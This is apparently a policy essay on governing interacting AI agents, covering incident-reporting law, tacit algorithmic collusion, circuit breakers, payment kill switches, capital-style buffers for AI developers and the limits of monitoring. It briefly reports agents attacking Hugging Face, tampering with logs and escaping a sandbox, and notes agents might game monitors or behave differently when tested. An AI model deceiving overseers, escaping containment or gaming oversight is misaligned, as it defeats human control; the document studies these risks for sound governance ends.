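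Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, conclude that the attack on Hugging Face may not have met this definition. Nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited. The agents may not have deceived OpenAI, and it is hard to show that one such attack makes a catastrophe much more likely. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, before outside investigators published their findings. The attempts to tamper with logs strengthen the case that the agents were deceptive, but the paper's broader objection still holds. A developer may need an investigation to know whether it has to report, yet the report is supposed to help start that investigation.

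Incident reports may contain little useful information, because the laws require little more than a date and a short summary. None of the incident categories refers to dealings between agents with different owners. Arnold and Llerena propose requiring reports of unexpected behaviour and safety failures before anyone is hurt, and giving authorities the power to investigate. These powers would help most if they covered every company involved in an incident, as well as the developer that reported it.

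Outside auditors could reveal some problems that a developer misses or prefers not to report. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to hire any. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House accord that includes an external auditor, internal controls and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable. An auditor who checked only one company would also miss problems that arise between companies.

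### Shared pricing algorithms

Competition law covers dealings between companies, but it usually requires some form of agreement or coordination. Five shops may be breaking the law if they hire the same pricing service and accept that it will use their confidential sales data to keep prices up, even if they never speak to one another. But if each shop uses its own agent and the agents learn to collude tacitly, there is usually no agreement to prosecute.

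The EU's highest court considered a case between these extremes in 2016. The operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system had sent travel agencies a message announcing a cap on discounts. The court ruled that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have colluded unless they publicly distanced themselves from it, reported it or produced other evidence to rebut the presumption, such as proof that they regularly gave larger discounts. For AI agents, it is unresolved whether a shop "knows" about a message that only its agent has read.

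California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, regulates *common pricing algorithms*, meaning methods that two or more companies use and that rely on competitors' data to influence prices. It bans using them as part of an anticompetitive agreement and bans coercing a company into adopting the prices they recommend. The law makes cases against a shared pricing service easier, but five shops with separate agents could still reach high prices without breaking it.

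The case against RealPage, an American company that supplies pricing software to landlords, is an example of the stronger kind. The US Justice Department accused it of using landlords' confidential data to help align rents, and in November 2025 the company agreed to a settlement that would limit its use of such data. The authorities could point to one company and the data it collected, but they would have neither if independent agents colluded tacitly.

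### Other countries and a model law

Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. Srinivasan describes it as the first government framework aimed specifically at agents. According to Nugteren, it recognises that interacting agents can create system-wide risks and that one agent's mistake can quickly spread to others. The framework gives regulators a shared description of the problem, but it is guidance and creates no new legal duties.

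China required incident reports for general-purpose AI before any American state did. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that in July 2025 only China and the EU had such requirements.

A United Nations model law on automated contracting deals more directly with transactions between agents, though it has no force until a country adopts it. As Reed and colleagues explain, it makes the user of an automated system responsible for the system's transactions unless the other party knew, or should have known, that the system was acting in a way its user did not intend. If a pricing agent offered a £430 washing machine for £4.30, the shop could argue that the buyer should have noticed, but a price of £390 would be harder to challenge. The rule helps two parties settle a mistaken deal but does not determine what either owes anyone else.

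### One incident with three owners

Suppose that in 2029, when all the AI Act's postponed rules apply, a shop's pricing agent lists a €430 washing machine for €43. Within two minutes, 60,000 households' purchasing agents, all from one company, order it. A payments company's agent wrongly flags the surge as fraud and stops all payments for six hours. Five thousand cafés each lose €400 in sales, or €2 million in total.

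| Company | What its agent did | What its own records show |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | Listed the wrong price | A pricing error, then a surge in orders |
| Purchasing service | Ordered the cheapest machine for each household | 60,000 orders that match customers' instructions |
| Payments company | Stopped payments to prevent fraud | A surge that looked like an attack |

None of these agents is likely to be high-risk under the AI Act. The pricing and purchasing agents are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the list's entry on credit scoring expressly excludes systems that detect financial fraud. Articles 72 and 73 therefore do not require anyone to study the interaction in advance or report it afterwards.

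The developers of the underlying models have duties under Article 55 if the models are capable enough. But a six-hour stoppage may not count as "irreversible", and the developers may not learn that their models were involved. DORA probably requires the payments company to report the outage. The company's supervisor could then learn why the payment agent reacted as it did, but would have to ask the other companies about the wrong price and the simultaneous orders, and DORA does not require them to answer.

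Victims could try to claim compensation under the EU's new product liability rules, which cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If two companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from either. An outsider's contribution to the damage does not reduce a company's liability to the victim. But the rules cover death, injury, lost personal data and some damage to property, not a café's lost sales. For those, the café would have to rely on national law, which varies within the EU.

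In California, the incident would not meet the definition in SB 53, because nobody was hurt and no model deceived its developer. The state's AB 316 would help the cafés a little. It prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm or that another company was at fault. The shop could blame the purchasing agents for the surge, the purchasing service could say its agents followed instructions, and the payments company could say it was guarding against fraud.

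Srinivasan describes several legal doctrines that fit such cases poorly. The law on faulty components assumes that a manufacturer chose the parts of its product, but nobody chose this combination of agents. Employers are liable for what their employees do at work, but none of the three companies authorised the others' agents. Courts can divide blame among several wrongdoers, but they need evidence of what each contributed.

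A claim can succeed even when a loss has several causes. The cafés would have lost nothing without the wrong price, the rush of orders and the decision to stop payments. If they could prove that two of the companies were careless and that this carelessness was a substantial cause, California law could make either company pay the full financial loss. The harder problem is that California negligence law often does not cover purely financial losses. In 2019, after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles, the state's supreme court ruled that local businesses could not recover lost income in negligence when they had suffered no injury or property damage. The cafés may have contracts with the payments company, but such contracts often limit compensation.

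The law therefore did not require anyone to test the three agents together, and it does not require anyone to collect all the records. The cafés may have no claim even if they can prove what happened. If the outage had also injured someone, the rule on financial losses would not block that person's claim, but they would still need evidence from all three companies.

Even complete records would not always show what caused a failure. Nugteren cites research by Zhang and colleagues in which advanced AI correctly identified the agent that had caused a team's failure only 53.5% of the time, and the exact step only 14.2% of the time. Human experts took more than 30 hours to label the logs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of cases.

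Srinivasan suggests that the law could presume that the developer of a coordinating agent is mainly responsible. This would work well when one agent assigns tasks to others, but not in the washing-machine incident, where no agent coordinated the rest. Shared liability for all the developers would cover more cases, but it could make a careful company pay for harm it had no practical way to prevent.

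The table compares how the main regimes deal with such interactions.

| Regime | Who owes duties | Must anyone examine dealings between different owners' agents? | After an incident with several causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 and the Code | Developers of the most capable models | Developers that follow the Code test their own models' tendency to collude | Each developer reports what it knows to the AI Office |
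| AI Act, high-risk rules | Mainly providers; most duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Each provider analyses its own system's interactions | Each provider investigates its own system |
| DORA | Financial firms; supervisors also oversee critical suppliers | No, but firms must consider dependence on suppliers | The affected financial firm reports the incident and its cause |
| EU and UK rules on algorithmic trading | Trading firms | Each firm must avoid contributing to a disorderly market | Supervisors can compare firms' trading records |
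| UK financial supervision | Financial firms and their senior managers | No general duty | Regulators can question the firms they supervise |
| UK critical third parties | Suppliers that the Treasury designates | No, but suppliers must map their own dependencies | The supplier reports to regulators and affected firms |
| Financial Stability Board's proposed practices | Nobody; the practices are voluntary | No; they concern each firm's own controls | No legal consequences |
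| White House accord | Nobody; six companies made voluntary commitments | No | No legal consequences |
| State laws on frontier developers | Developers of the most advanced models | No | Reports mostly follow serious harm |
| California's AB 316 | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | No | Defendants cannot blame the AI's autonomy, but can blame one another |
| Competition law | Companies that coordinate prices | No, but authorities can investigate suspected agreements | Usually no liability if each agent adapted independently |
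| Singapore's framework | Nobody; it is guidance | It draws attention to the risk | No legal consequences |

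## Stress tests, pauses and limits on shared dependence

Central banks and researchers are working on several instruments that could prevent or limit failures like the washing-machine incident.

| Instrument | What someone measures | What triggers action | What then happens | What it mainly weakens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress test | How agents react to a simulated shock | Results worse than a set level | Firms or supervisors change the agents' limits or design | Feedback loops |
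| Pause | Prices, message rates, use of resources | A sudden jump | Agents slow down or stop | Fast feedback loops and contagion |
| Control of payments | The value, volume and purpose of agents' payments | Unusual activity or an emergency | Payments companies cap or refuse payments | Contagion through transactions |
| Safety buffers | A model's power, autonomy, reach and testing | A score in a higher tier | The developer must test more and restrict the model | Failures at large developers |
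| Limits on shared dependence | The share of a service that relies on one model | A share above the cap, or a failed model | Deployers move work to another model | Common exposure |

### Simulated markets with AI investors

Bank regulators already run stress tests, which estimate what a bank would lose in, for example, a deep recession. If the bank's capital would fall too low, regulators can make it raise more. Testing AI agents is harder because supervisors don't know how agents would react in a crisis and can't find out from the records of earlier crises.

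In June 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, announced a joint simulation with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to study this. In the simulated market described in BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), some asset managers will follow fixed rules and others will run on language models. The researchers will compare how the managers interpret information, divide their money between assets and respond to constraints, and will look for conditions that make their decisions more or less alike. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports that Breeden wants to learn which aspects of an agent's design could cause herding.

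There appear to be no published results yet, and BIS still listed the project as ongoing in August 2026. The constraints may be its most useful addition to earlier experiments. Language models priced assets fairly sensibly in several of those experiments, but they faced no constraint like the borrowing limit that forced the ten funds to sell.

Researchers could report the results using g, the feedback measure from the selling spiral. Suppose a 2% fall in price grows to 3% when all the managers follow fixed rules, and to 5% when they run on language models. The total fall equals the initial fall divided by 1 − g, so g is about 0.33 with fixed rules and 0.6 with language models. Researchers could then change one feature at a time, such as the share of managers on the same model, to see which changes lower g.

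A simulation like this can show that a design is dangerous under stated conditions before any firm uses it, but it is much weaker evidence that a design is safe. If 300 independent simulated crises produced no run, researchers could say with 95% confidence only that runs occur in less than about 1% of such crises. Real agents will probably use later models and instructions that the researchers have never seen, and agents may behave differently if they recognise a test.

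Project Logos also has no pass mark, so a bad result would not oblige any firm to change its agents. If supervisors added a pass mark, many firms might copy the first design that passed, and the test would then have exposed them to the same weaknesses.

In April 2026, Breeden told Parliament that the Bank of England's work on AI scenarios would inform its broader stress testing, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability*. In October, Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported that the Bank was considering a dedicated test.

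The Bank's firmest plan concerns cyberattacks. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the 2027 test of firms' operational resilience will include threats from advanced AI, and that the Bank is preparing an exercise on how authorities would respond to several cyber incidents at once. These tests could show how firms cope with an attack or an outage, but not whether individually sound trading agents would set off a selling spiral.

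### Pauses in several steps

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose circuit breakers for whole populations of agents. They worry that many limited agents could together match people at every kind of task without any developer planning it. They want agents to trade with one another in controlled markets that have only a few monitored connections to the outside world.

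Automatic monitors would watch for volatility, a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, or agents creating new tools unusually quickly. The response would come in steps:

- The market first raises transaction costs or limits the number of requests for the fastest agents, or for one part of the market.
- It can also quarantine particular agents and cap the resources they use.
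- In the most serious cases, it pauses all non-essential activity by agents.

After a full pause, activity resumes once someone has classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

A limit on requests allows more time to respond. If it stretched the doubling time of the mistaken orders in the earlier example from 30 seconds to a minute, they would grow about a thousandfold in ten minutes instead of a millionfold.

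Higher transaction costs work best against agents that send huge numbers of messages. A fee of 0.1p per message would cost a pricing agent that sends 100,000 messages £100 a day, but a purchasing agent that sends 50 only 5p. The fee would hardly deter one of the ten funds, which has to sell £18 million of bonds and may need only a few hundred messages. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that small taxes on interactions also carry risks.

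Stopping an agent also does not stop the work it has already passed to others. The paper therefore proposes that the market track every task an agent delegates and have a safe procedure for restarting agents after a mistaken pause. Both depend on records of each handover, which companies do not yet keep in a common format.

False alarms could be frequent. If a monitor checks the market once a minute, with a one in 100,000 chance of a false alarm each time, it will cause about five needless pauses a year. In a payment system, a needless pause is the kind of failure the breaker should prevent. The payments company's agent in the washing-machine incident caused a similar failure when it mistook a surge of orders for fraud. Exempting essential payments would help, but someone must decide in advance which ones qualify, and agents making other payments would have a reason to label them essential.

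### What stock markets have learned from pauses

Trading pauses have helped in some crises. In the 2010 flash crash, prices recovered just after the five-second pause in E-Mini trading. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 triggered a 15-minute halt in American share trading on four days. An industry working group later concluded that the halts had worked as intended and seemed to have calmed the market.

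China's experience was very different. From January 2016, a 5% move in the CSI 300 share index paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The index hit both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, and again on 7 January, when it reached the second within about two minutes of reopening. The market was open for only about a quarter of an hour that day. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days, saying that its harm outweighed its benefits.

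The regulator mentioned a *magnet effect*, in which traders rush to sell before a pause, which makes the pause more likely. Suppose the price is 94 and trading stops at 93. A trader expects to get 95 by waiting if trading continues, but only 88 if a pause comes first. If h is the probability of a pause, waiting is worth 95 − 7h on average. The trader therefore sells at 94 once h exceeds about 14%, and each such sale pushes the price closer to 93.

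Whether a pause encourages early selling depends on how the market reopens and how far apart the thresholds are. If the market reopened with an orderly auction at which the trader could expect 93.5, the trader would be better off selling early only if h exceeded about 67%. China's two thresholds were just two percentage points apart, whereas the next American threshold after 7% is 13%, so Chinese traders who had not sold before the first threshold had good reason to hurry before the second.

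Research on the magnet effect is mixed. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Hui Chen and colleagues (2024) use a theoretical model to show that a breaker can raise volatility and make a halt more likely as the price nears the threshold. Cho and colleagues (2003) found that share prices in Taiwan accelerated towards their upper daily limits, with only weak evidence of the same effect at the lower limits. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain, where reaching a limit led to a short auction for that share alone. The breaker also cannot explain all of China's losses, since shares fell by about another 5% on 11 January, when the rule was no longer in force.

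AI agents could strengthen a magnet effect, because many of them could calculate the same h and sell in the same second. No experiment appears to have tested this. Tomašev and colleagues propose hiding details of the monitoring system from agents so that they can't game it. Secrecy might reduce the rush to sell, but agents could estimate a hidden threshold from earlier pauses, and firms would find it hard to plan for a rule they could not read.

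Pausing only part of a market can create new dangers. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges halted trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times. Traders then struggled to price funds that held the halted shares, and some funds fell far below the value of what they owned. Similarly, if a market paused pricing agents but not purchasing agents, the purchasing agents would keep placing orders at prices that nobody was correcting.

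### Payment systems as a point of control

Denton proposed in September 2025 that payment systems could be the control point for AI agents in general. Governments already try to control the development of powerful models through the supply of advanced chips, but this gives them little influence over how people use a trained model. An agent that can spend money can hire people, rent computing power and buy advertising.

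Payments suit this purpose because they can be counted, detected and refused, and because most pass through a few companies. Governments use the same features to enforce sanctions and rules against money laundering. Denton points out that such controls need not be perfect, as long as they make unwanted activity difficult enough.

The proposal would add controls to the register of agents' wallets described earlier. Payments companies could limit what agents may buy, tighten the rules for software that connects to payment systems, and prepare to refuse agents' payments in an emergency. Denton calls withdrawing access a de facto "kill switch". He suggests that a central bank could hold the emergency powers and consumer regulators could run the register, or a new authority could do both. If the fears about agents prove exaggerated, governments can relax the rules.

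These controls would be most effective against faults that spread through payments. Refusing to pay for a mistaken order, for example, keeps the mistake from reaching the shop's suppliers. The controls would do much less to stop a false news report from spreading between agents.

Agents could also keep operating without the payment systems Denton has in mind, most obviously by using cryptocurrency, at least until they need ordinary money. Denton expects even decentralised networks to develop a few important exchanges and issuers that could serve as control points. Some issuers can already block payments. In 2022, Circle froze about $75,000 of its digital dollars in accounts linked to Tornado Cash, a service under American sanctions.

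Prepaid services are a more ordinary problem. An agent that has £50,000 of cloud credit and uses £5,000 a day could run for ten days after its last payment. Two agents could also trade computing time for data without any payment, or use balances inside one company's platform that no bank sees. Regulators could extend the rules to large platforms and cloud companies, but they would then have to oversee more than a few familiar payment firms.

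Denton goes too far when he writes that AI systems without financial access cannot act at a meaningful scale. OpenAI had already supplied the computing power for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so blocking their payments would not have stopped them.

Refusing all agents' payments in an emergency would also stop legitimate purchases. Payment processing is concentrated in a few large companies, which makes the control practical but also means that a false alarm at one of them could affect millions of people.

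### Buffers for the most important AI companies

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, adapts the rules that governments introduced for banks after 2008. Those rules require the most important banks to hold extra capital because their failure could harm the whole financial system. Mehta would similarly designate companies as "Systemically Important AI Institutions" if their failure or compromise could have serious effects because of their models' abilities, their share of computing power or the number of systems that depend on them.

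The proposal starts with models that developers use internally, because they are often more capable than released models and face fewer rules. It scores each model's potential to cause widespread harm by its *effective compute-at-risk*:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the number of calculations used to train the model. A measures the model's autonomy, and R measures its reach, the share of users and systems it could affect. A and R both run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the level of the industry's most autonomous system for A and its most widely deployed system for R.

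Mehta's worked example is a hypothetical research agent, Model X, with about 400 internal users. It has many tools and a lasting memory but cannot deploy code by itself. Its reach extends beyond these users because other systems use code it writes.

| Factor | Best estimate | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| C | 3 × 10²⁶ | Disclosed by the developer |
| A | 0.70 | 0.55 to 0.85 |
| R | 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.25 |
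| ECAR | 3.15 × 10²⁵ | Up to 6.4 × 10²⁵ |

In this example, the strictest tier begins at 5 × 10²⁵. The best estimate for Model X is below that, but the rule uses the upper end of the range, so Model X falls into the strictest tier. This gives developers a reason to disclose more, since better information can narrow the range.

Two other scores then determine what the developer must do. One adds up the hours experts have spent attacking the model in tests, giving more weight to independent testers and to those with fuller access. Model X has 1,680 hours of testing, but 1,200 of them came from the developer's own team, and the weighted total is 588, below the 1,000 required by the strictest tier. The other score measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. Model X gets 0.62, and the same tier requires 0.75.

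The developer must therefore isolate the model further, stop it from writing code that other systems use until an independent audit is complete, and give it no new users or tools. The developer must also pay for more outside testing. All these thresholds are illustrative.

Evaluators probably can't measure autonomy and reach precisely enough to assign tiers reliably. If they put the upper end of Model X's reach at 0.19 instead of 0.25, its score would be 4.8 × 10²⁵, and it would leave the strictest tier. They can easily count 400 users, but would find it harder to judge how far those users' code could spread an error.

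A more serious flaw of the relative scale is that a model's score can fall without the model becoming safer. Suppose another developer releases a model with twice the reach of the previous leader. Model X's reach score then halves, and its ECAR falls to 3.2 × 10²⁵. Mehta counts the moving scale as an advantage because it keeps up with the industry, but a macroprudential measure should rise when the whole industry becomes more exposed. On this scale, the most autonomous system always scores 1 for autonomy, even if it becomes more autonomous.

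Multiplying by C also gives small models little weight. A payment agent on a model trained with 10²⁴ calculations would score only 10²⁴ even with maximum autonomy and reach, about a sixty-fourth of Model X's score. If it ran most of a country's payments, its failure would probably matter much more than so low a score reflects. Designation can take account of a company's wider importance, but the score itself repeats the AI Act's focus on the most capable models.

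Mehta anticipates some of these problems. Evaluators would use standard tables to score each factor, developers would publish their own scores next to the standard ones, and outside auditors could check both. A minimum value for reach would prevent a powerful model from scoring zero just because it runs in a sandbox. That minimum is sensible, since OpenAI's agents escaped from their sandbox.

The proposal also includes measures that apply across companies. Requirements would tighten when capabilities advance quickly and loosen when progress slows. A central coordinator would look for links between developers, such as shared cloud companies, training data and tools. It would raise an alert if, for example, the same way of bypassing safeguards worked at two developers within one reporting period. These alerts address common exposure more directly than ECAR does, but Mehta accepts that the necessary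 measurements don't yet exist.

A bank's capital can absorb a loss after it occurs, whereas Mehta's buffers are tests and restrictions that can only make failures less likely. Nagaraj and Lee also find no equivalent of capital for harm caused by agents. Mehta adds that AI has no lender of last resort and that scores based on estimates could give false reassurance.

The coordinator could also become dangerous, because a government could use the developers' safety reports to pressure companies it disliked. Mehta suggests legal limits on the use of the data, court review, and laws that expire unless legislators renew them. The first version would be a voluntary pilot because the American agencies that would run it have no power to demand the reports.

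### Caps, fallbacks and diversity

A cap on shared dependence would limit how much of an important service could rely on one model. For example, regulators could prohibit any model from processing more than 30% of the payments made by agents in a country. Payments companies would report each model's share, and once a model reached the limit, new deployers would have to choose another.

In Nagaraj and Lee's example of a common shock, expected shortfall (the average harm in the worst 5% of episodes) was 0.75 when the whole fleet used one model. It would fall to about 0.43 if four models each served a quarter of the fleet and failed independently, each as often as the single model. Expected harm across all episodes would stay at 0.18, because faults would be more frequent but each would affect fewer agents. If the four models always failed together, expected shortfall would remain at 0.75.

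A cap leads to more errors if one model is better than the rest. Suppose the best model mishandles one payment in 10,000 and the others each mishandle two. With ten million payments a day, moving 70% of them from the best model to the others would raise the number of errors from 1,000 to 1,700 a day. Regulators would have to compare these certain small losses with a rare large one whose probability nobody knows.

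A charge that rises with a model's share would be more flexible than a fixed limit. Deployers with a strong reason to use the popular model could pay the charge, while others would switch. Tomašev and colleagues suggest charging agents for actions that add to systemic risk, like a pollution tax. Setting the right charge would require an estimate of the harm, but that estimate is also missing.

Caps on each model's share would miss dependence on a shared cloud company. Two models with a 25% share each would both comply, even if they ran on the same cloud and one outage could stop both. Britain's regime for critical third parties could reveal such links once the Treasury designates suppliers. In April 2026, a Treasury minister said she expected the first decisions that year, according to Reuters.

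A *tested fallback* instead lets firms share their favourite model in normal times but requires a second one that can take over. The firm monitors errors and response times and switches when either gets too high. This helps in an outage, but a model that gives plausible wrong answers may never trigger the switch.

A fallback that nobody uses may fail when a firm needs it. To guard against this, the firm can send it a small share of ordinary work all the time. If a payments company sends 5% of its million daily payments to the fallback, the fallback handles 50,000 a day. A fault that affects one payment in 1,000 would then show up about 50 times a day, provided that someone checks the results. The firm has to pay for a second set of tests, contracts and staff skills, and for spare computing power that it rarely needs.

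The market as a whole must also have enough spare capacity, since thousands of firms may need the same fallback at once. For the most basic services, older software with fixed rules may be a better fallback because it would not share the language models' faults. It could approve small payments to familiar shops and hold the rest.

*Diversity requirements* would go further by making firms use different models even in normal times. A rule that only counted suppliers would achieve little if their models made the same mistakes. Regulators would have to measure how often different models failed on the same realistic tasks, and repeat the tests after each update. Some common risk would remain if agents copied one another under stress.

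### When monitoring comes too late

Nagaraj and Lee argue that only prevention, not watching agents and reacting to what they do, can lower the risk of an irreversible event. By prevention they mean making the event impossible or less likely in advance, for example by removing an agent's permission to send money.

Their proof assumes that irreversible events occur at random at an average rate of Λ per year, which no monitor can influence. The chance of at least one in T years is then

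1 − e^(−ΛT)

If an event occurs once every 50 years on average, the chance of at least one in ten years is 18%. The formula does not include the number of monitors, so adding more leaves the chance at 18%. Removing enough permissions to halve the rate would lower it to 9.5%.

The conclusion that more monitors will not help depends almost entirely on the assumption that monitors cannot affect the rate. Nagaraj and Lee defend this assumption for acts that take no time, since a monitor learns of such an act only when it is complete. But many dangerous acts pass through a stage at which someone could stop them. If review stops each act in time with probability q, independently of the others, the rate falls to (1 − q)Λ.

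| Share of acts that review stops | Chance of an irreversible event in ten years |
|---|---|
| 0% | 18% |
| 50% | 9.5% |
| 90% | 2.0% |
| 99% | 0.2% |

Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge this limitation. A related theorem in their monograph, about a single agent, assumes that review cannot stop the irreversible act, and they say the result weakens if it can. In their numerical example, the average irreversible loss in the worst 1% of episodes is about $148,000, while the operator will accept only $2,500. Review could in principle replace prevention, but if it stopped acts regardless of their size, it would have to stop about 98% of them to meet that limit.

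High volumes make this harder. In one of their simulations where review can block harmful acts, the chance that one still gets through levels off at about 0.00066 per session. For an operator with a million sessions a year, that means about 660 irreversible events a year. Like all their figures, these are illustrative.

Nagaraj and Lee also accept that a delay between an agent's decision and its final effect gives monitors a chance to intervene. They classify the delay as prevention because someone must build it into the system in advance, so part of their disagreement with supporters of monitoring is about words. A bank that holds a large payment for an hour while a person checks it needs both the delay and the review to stop a mistaken payment.

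They agree that monitoring is valuable for harm that builds up gradually. In one example, a trading agent's borrowing drifts towards its limit and would reach it in 20 seconds. A monitor that checks every tenth of a second needs about 3.5 seconds to detect the problem with confidence, which leaves time to intervene. If the same monitor checked only every 30 seconds, it would need more than 17 minutes. Adding monitors that all read the same log would help little, because one false entry could make them all wrong.

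Ordinary payments can be delayed too. Since October 2024, British law has let payments companies hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reason to suspect fraud. If a company applied this rule to ten million agent payments a day and flagged one in 1,000, its staff would have to check 10,000 payments a day. That would take 50 people doing 200 checks each per day, and honest customers whose payments were flagged would have to wait.

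Some acts cannot usefully be delayed. An agent that has read a patient's medical records can leak them through any message it sends, and nobody can undo the leak. The safest control is to withhold the records, but the agent may need them to do its job.
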